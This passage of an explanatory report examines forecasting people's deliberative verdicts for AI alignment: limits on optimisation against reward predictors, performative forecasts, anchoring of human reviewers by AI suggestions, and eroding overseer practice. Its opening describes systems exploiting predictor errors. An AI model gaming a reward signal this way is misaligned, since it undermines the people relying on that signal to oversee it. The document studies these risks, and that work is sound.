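These methods work only if the predictor's estimated uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which reward models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors. If the predictor overrates a trick and its estimated uncertainty is low, the trick is not penalised. Good but unfamiliar ideas do receive the full penalty, which makes the system more conventional.

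A predictor may be unsure because it has seen few similar cases, or because people remain divided however long they deliberate. Penalising the first kind of uncertainty protects against exploitation, but penalising the second would teach a system to avoid any proposal that divides people, even one that most would support. The developer can separate the two only by having several people or panels judge the same cases.

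### Limits on optimisation

The simplest countermeasure is to optimise less. With normally distributed errors, this gives up some real improvement, since choosing from 100 outputs instead of 1,000 lowers the expected quality from 2.3 to 1.8. With heavy-tailed errors, the same change raises it from 0.08 to 0.3.

A KL penalty is the usual way to impose a limit during reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty considerably reduces exploitation but restricts what the system can learn. A limit that suits one method may be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n.

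For heavy-tailed errors, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that caps the influence of extreme scores. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the errors, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps score inflation bounded.

A developer still has to decide where to set the limit. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) sets it using a small number of samples whose true reward is known. To set it using deliberation, the developer could have the predictor choose the best of 10 outputs for some questions, of 100 for others and of 1,000 for the rest. People would then deliberate on a random selection from each group, and the developer would stop increasing the number of outputs when approval stopped rising. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval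 from 66% to 58% between two settings, at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 570 deliberations at each setting. At five hours per deliberation, that is 5,700 hours in total. The developer would have to repeat the test after retraining either the predictor or the system.

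## When predictions influence or replace deliberation

A developer who audits a predictor assumes that people would reach the same verdicts without it. This assumption becomes doubtful once people see the predictor's forecasts. If forecasts replace most deliberations, the developer also has few new verdicts to check the predictor against.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the outcome it forecasts. The idea is old in the social sciences, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a mathematical form for machine learning. In the paper's simplest example, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects them to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

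Ordinary tests measure a model's error on a fixed set of outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues measure it on the outcomes that occur when the model is in use:

performative risk of θ = average error of θ on D(θ)

Here θ is the model and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it. They illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe a deliberation. Suppose 70% of people would approve a proposal after deliberating without a forecast. If they see one, it draws some of them towards the side it favours:

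approval = 70% + 0.25 × (forecast − 50%)

The table follows a predictor that the developer retrains on each new set of verdicts.

| | Forecast | Approval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast hidden | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Forecast shown | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| After one retraining | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| After many retrainings | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Forecast with the lowest error | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

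Showing the forecasts cuts the error from 0.210 to 0.179, although the predictor has learned nothing more about how people think. By the fourth row, the predictor is also perfectly calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the outcomes it helps produce gives the same model. Someone who saw only the new verdicts could not tell that the answer without a forecast was 70%.

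The last row is more worrying because a developer looking for the forecast with the lowest error would choose 90%, which is 10 points too high. A more extreme forecast brings people closer to agreement, which makes them easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the outcomes, but it can fail to converge otherwise. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes instead that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. He proves that a suitably constrained form of retraining then converges to the direction of that part, however strongly the model influences outcomes. For the proposal above, this would preserve the fact that people lean in favour but not the figure of 70%.

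### Seeing the model's answer first

Experiments on *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, suggest that the effect can be strong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first, depending on how the screen presented them.

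GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the same answers were scored against the new labels. Unaided workers labelled 4 quotations as describing people who based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who had seen suggestions labelled 19 that way. Agreement also rose. When the suggestions came already highlighted, the overlap with labels that all five workers chose went from 8% to 38%. A developer who estimated the noise ceiling from such labels would greatly overestimate how much people agree.

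These workers spent about a minute on each quotation, and the suggestions were not forecasts of their own verdicts. Telling someone that she will probably favour assisted dying after a weekend's discussion might influence her less than the suggestions influenced the workers, or might annoy her into opposing it. If it did annoy her into opposing it, the forecast would look less accurate than it was.

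People are also less likely to overrule an AI system when doing so takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked readings of emissions figures in company reports, which the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI system's. Requiring some participants to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error led them to accept more wrong readings. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. A company that makes reviewers write a justification only when they overrule a predicted verdict should therefore expect them to overrule fewer.

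An AI can help people without telling them the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check factual claims about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. When the fact-checker was right, people who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Also showing its reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

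Showing people two answers instead of one is a weaker remedy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the second answer helped people catch the model's mistakes.

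### Keeping forecasts out of audits

The straightforward remedy is to hide the forecast from everyone deliberating on an audited case until they have given their verdicts. Moderators and briefing writers should not see it either, since they could reveal it unintentionally. A developer who records a forecast in advance should therefore keep it sealed until the verdicts are in. Participants can still receive sources, as Elizabeth Van Nostrand did in the 2019 forecasting study, although a one-sided selection could also reveal the forecast.

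The choice of cases can also give a hint. If people know they receive only outputs the predictor doubts, they will look harder for faults. Mixing in randomly chosen cases, without saying which they are, reduces this problem and provides the random audits a developer needs anyway.

A developer could measure the influence of forecasts by showing them in some audits and hiding them in others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% approval at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,250 independent verdicts with forecasts and 1,250 without. At five hours per verdict, that is 12,500 hours, which is much more work than hiding the forecasts in every audit.

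Hiding a forecast in one case does not undo any influence from predictions people have already encountered elsewhere. They may have read news reports of what the public is predicted to think, or spent years talking to chatbots trained on predicted verdicts. In DeliberationBench, conversations of about ten minutes were enough to shift people's views on policy. An audit of people exposed in these ways would accurately record their current views, including any influence from earlier predictions.

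### When fresh judgments run short

A successful predictor gives its developer a reason to hold fewer deliberations. If the developer replaces the missing verdicts with predicted ones in the training data, the predictor is increasingly trained on its own output. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a proof that generative models retrained partly on their own output stabilize if that output makes up a small enough share of the data. But a stable model can still miss changes in the public's views.

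Suppose that support for a proposal falls from 60% to 40%, while the predictor still forecasts 60%. The developer retrains it on a mixture of 5% real verdicts and 95% of its own earlier forecasts. If the new model matches the average of its labels, it forecasts

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 60% = 59%

After n rounds, the remaining error is 20 × 0.95ⁿ points, so halving it takes 14 rounds, or three and a half years at one round every three months. Training only on recent real verdicts would avoid the delay, but the developer must have kept them separate from the predicted ones and must have enough of them.

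The new data a predictor needs depends on what has changed. When a fact changes, such as the cost of a reactor, the developer may be able to add the new figure to the predictor's input without holding another deliberation. This works only if the predictor has learned how people's verdicts depend on cost. When AI systems start producing a new kind of output, people have to deliberate on examples of it. When values change, people have to answer the old questions again. Jain and colleagues expect that people will always have to supply new answers, because human values keep evolving and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

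A developer can check whether values are changing by giving the same set of old cases to new panels every year. Some verdicts will differ by chance, as they did between the paired NeurIPS committees. If more verdicts change than chance would explain, or if most change in the same direction, that would suggest opinions have changed.

### Losing practice

People who rarely judge difficult cases may become worse at it, though the evidence for this is indirect. In Jain and colleagues' study, the unaided fact-checking accuracy of people drawn from the same pool rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, seeing the AI system's evidence no longer helped them, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, so people would plausibly lose some of the skill without it, but they did not test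 this.

The first effect of using AI may be a loss of motivation. Beck and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which people performed better while working with AI but became less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

Random audits give people some practice, though perhaps not much per person. If ten cases a day are divided among 1,000 overseers, with one person per case, each overseer deliberates about once every 100 days. A team of 20 would each get a case every other day and stay in practice, but the team's peculiarities would affect every label. A pool between these sizes, with some turnover, is a reasonable compromise. The developer could also include outputs with known faults to check whether people still notice them.

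Paying for this practice becomes harder to justify as AI systems improve. On Xu and colleagues' questions, which had known answers, people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong only 8.9% of the time. Sending questions to people according to stated confidence raised overall accuracy by just 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. A manager who looked only at those figures might stop asking people. The argument is much weaker for questions about what people themselves would want, because there the aim is to predict their considered judgment.

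### A forecast is not a decision

A council would still have reasons to convene a citizens' panel even if it could predict the panel's decision almost perfectly. Similarly, authorities hold elections even in constituencies where everyone knows who will win.

One reason is that taking part can benefit the participants. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation is a social process involving trust, empathy and understanding, and that friction between people is often an important part of it. He objects to the Habermas Machine because its participants never deal with each other directly, and because the study did not measure whether they came to respect each other more. The post reports no experiment, but America in One Room gives his argument some support. Democrats and Republicans left the event in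 Dallas with warmer feelings towards each other, which a forecast of their views on refugees could not have produced.

Participants can also change the question. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues describe the US system for allocating donated kidneys, which took account of patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After public consultations, a new formula weighed ten factors. A forecast of public support for the old formula might have shown that people disliked it, but it would not have produced the new one.

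Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that democratic legitimacy depends on accountable human decisions, so language models should assist human judgment rather than replace it. Residents can ask a councillor why she voted for a housing law, and can vote her out. If she answers by citing a forecast of 58% support, she is relying on the authority of people who never made the decision and can't explain it. Sætra adds that people may see a machine as neutral and examine its conclusions less critically.

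Some of these objections also apply to deliberative polls. When a panel of 200 deliberates, millions of other citizens take no part, and they have to accept the panel's conclusion as a guide to what they would have thought. But the panel's members have at least considered the arguments themselves, and they can explain their reasons to everyone else.

The case for predictions is strongest where nobody would otherwise deliberate. Tessler and colleagues describe what Fishkin calls a *trilemma*, the difficulty of including everyone, giving them equal influence and having them think carefully at the same time. Deliberation can also take a long time (20 years for the kidney consultations). No company will assemble a citizens' panel to decide how its chatbot should answer one awkward question, so the realistic alternatives to a forecast are users' clicks or an employee's guess. A tested forecast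 of considered opinion could be better than either. If the employee expects most people to approve of an answer and the forecast is that only 30% would, the company has a good reason to ask real people.

Cheap forecasts could also displace deliberations that would otherwise have taken place. A council that has a forecast may cut the budget for its citizens' panel, then justify relying on the forecast because no panel is available. Giving affected people a right to demand an actual deliberation would limit this. If they challenged 1% of 10,000 predicted verdicts, the 100 deliberations would take only 500 hours at five hours each.

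### Who disappears from the forecast

A forecast can get the overall result nearly right while misrepresenting the people whose views it predicts. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), cited by Jang and colleagues, found that language models standing in for people can misportray identity groups and *flatten* them, making their members seem more alike than they are. Jang and colleagues' own persona agents had the same fault.

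Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the public, and 60% of its members support a law. If a model predicts that every member supports it, the error raises the national forecast by only 4 points, but the model misses every opponent in the minority. Comparing national totals would hardly reveal this. The developer has to compare the predicted and real spread of opinion within each group, which requires enough real verdicts from each group.

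Models can also misinterpret what people mean. Zaghouani cites fieldwork in Senegal by Schaffer, who found that Wolof speakers use *demokaraasi* to emphasise solidarity and collective security more than a choice between competing candidates. A model that treated the word as equivalent to the English "democracy" could misinterpret their reasons even if it predicted their votes correctly.

### Simulations as a source of arguments

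Jang and colleagues argue against using simulated participants in place of the public, but see a possible role for them in *argument surfacing*, collecting reasons and perspectives for people to examine. The number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled over the course of a discussion. An organiser could run many simulated discussions, remove duplicate arguments, and give the rest to the panel or to the people who write its briefing.

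This use does not require the agents to have the right opinions in the right proportions. People can reject a bad argument that an agent produces, but a missing argument does more harm, because readers of a long and apparently balanced list may not notice the gap. Arguments from groups that models portray as more uniform than they are will probably be missing most often. Zaghouani warns that language models can amplify dominant framings of an issue, and recommends treating their output as hypotheses for experts and the public to check.

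Jang and colleagues could not test whether their agents' arguments reflected those of real people, because the surveys they used recorded only opinions. A researcher could test this by having agents generate a list of arguments before a real deliberation, keeping it from the participants, and then counting how many of each group's arguments were on the list. If the list covered the participants' arguments well, later panels could see it after writing down their own reasons, without figures for how many agents supported each side.

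Jang and colleagues also suggest an overview of the agents' positions and reasons, with a way to trace how each view developed, so that people don't have to read every transcript. An organiser who shows this overview to a panel before it deliberates should leave out the positions, because seeing where the agents ended up would affect the panel much as a forecast would.
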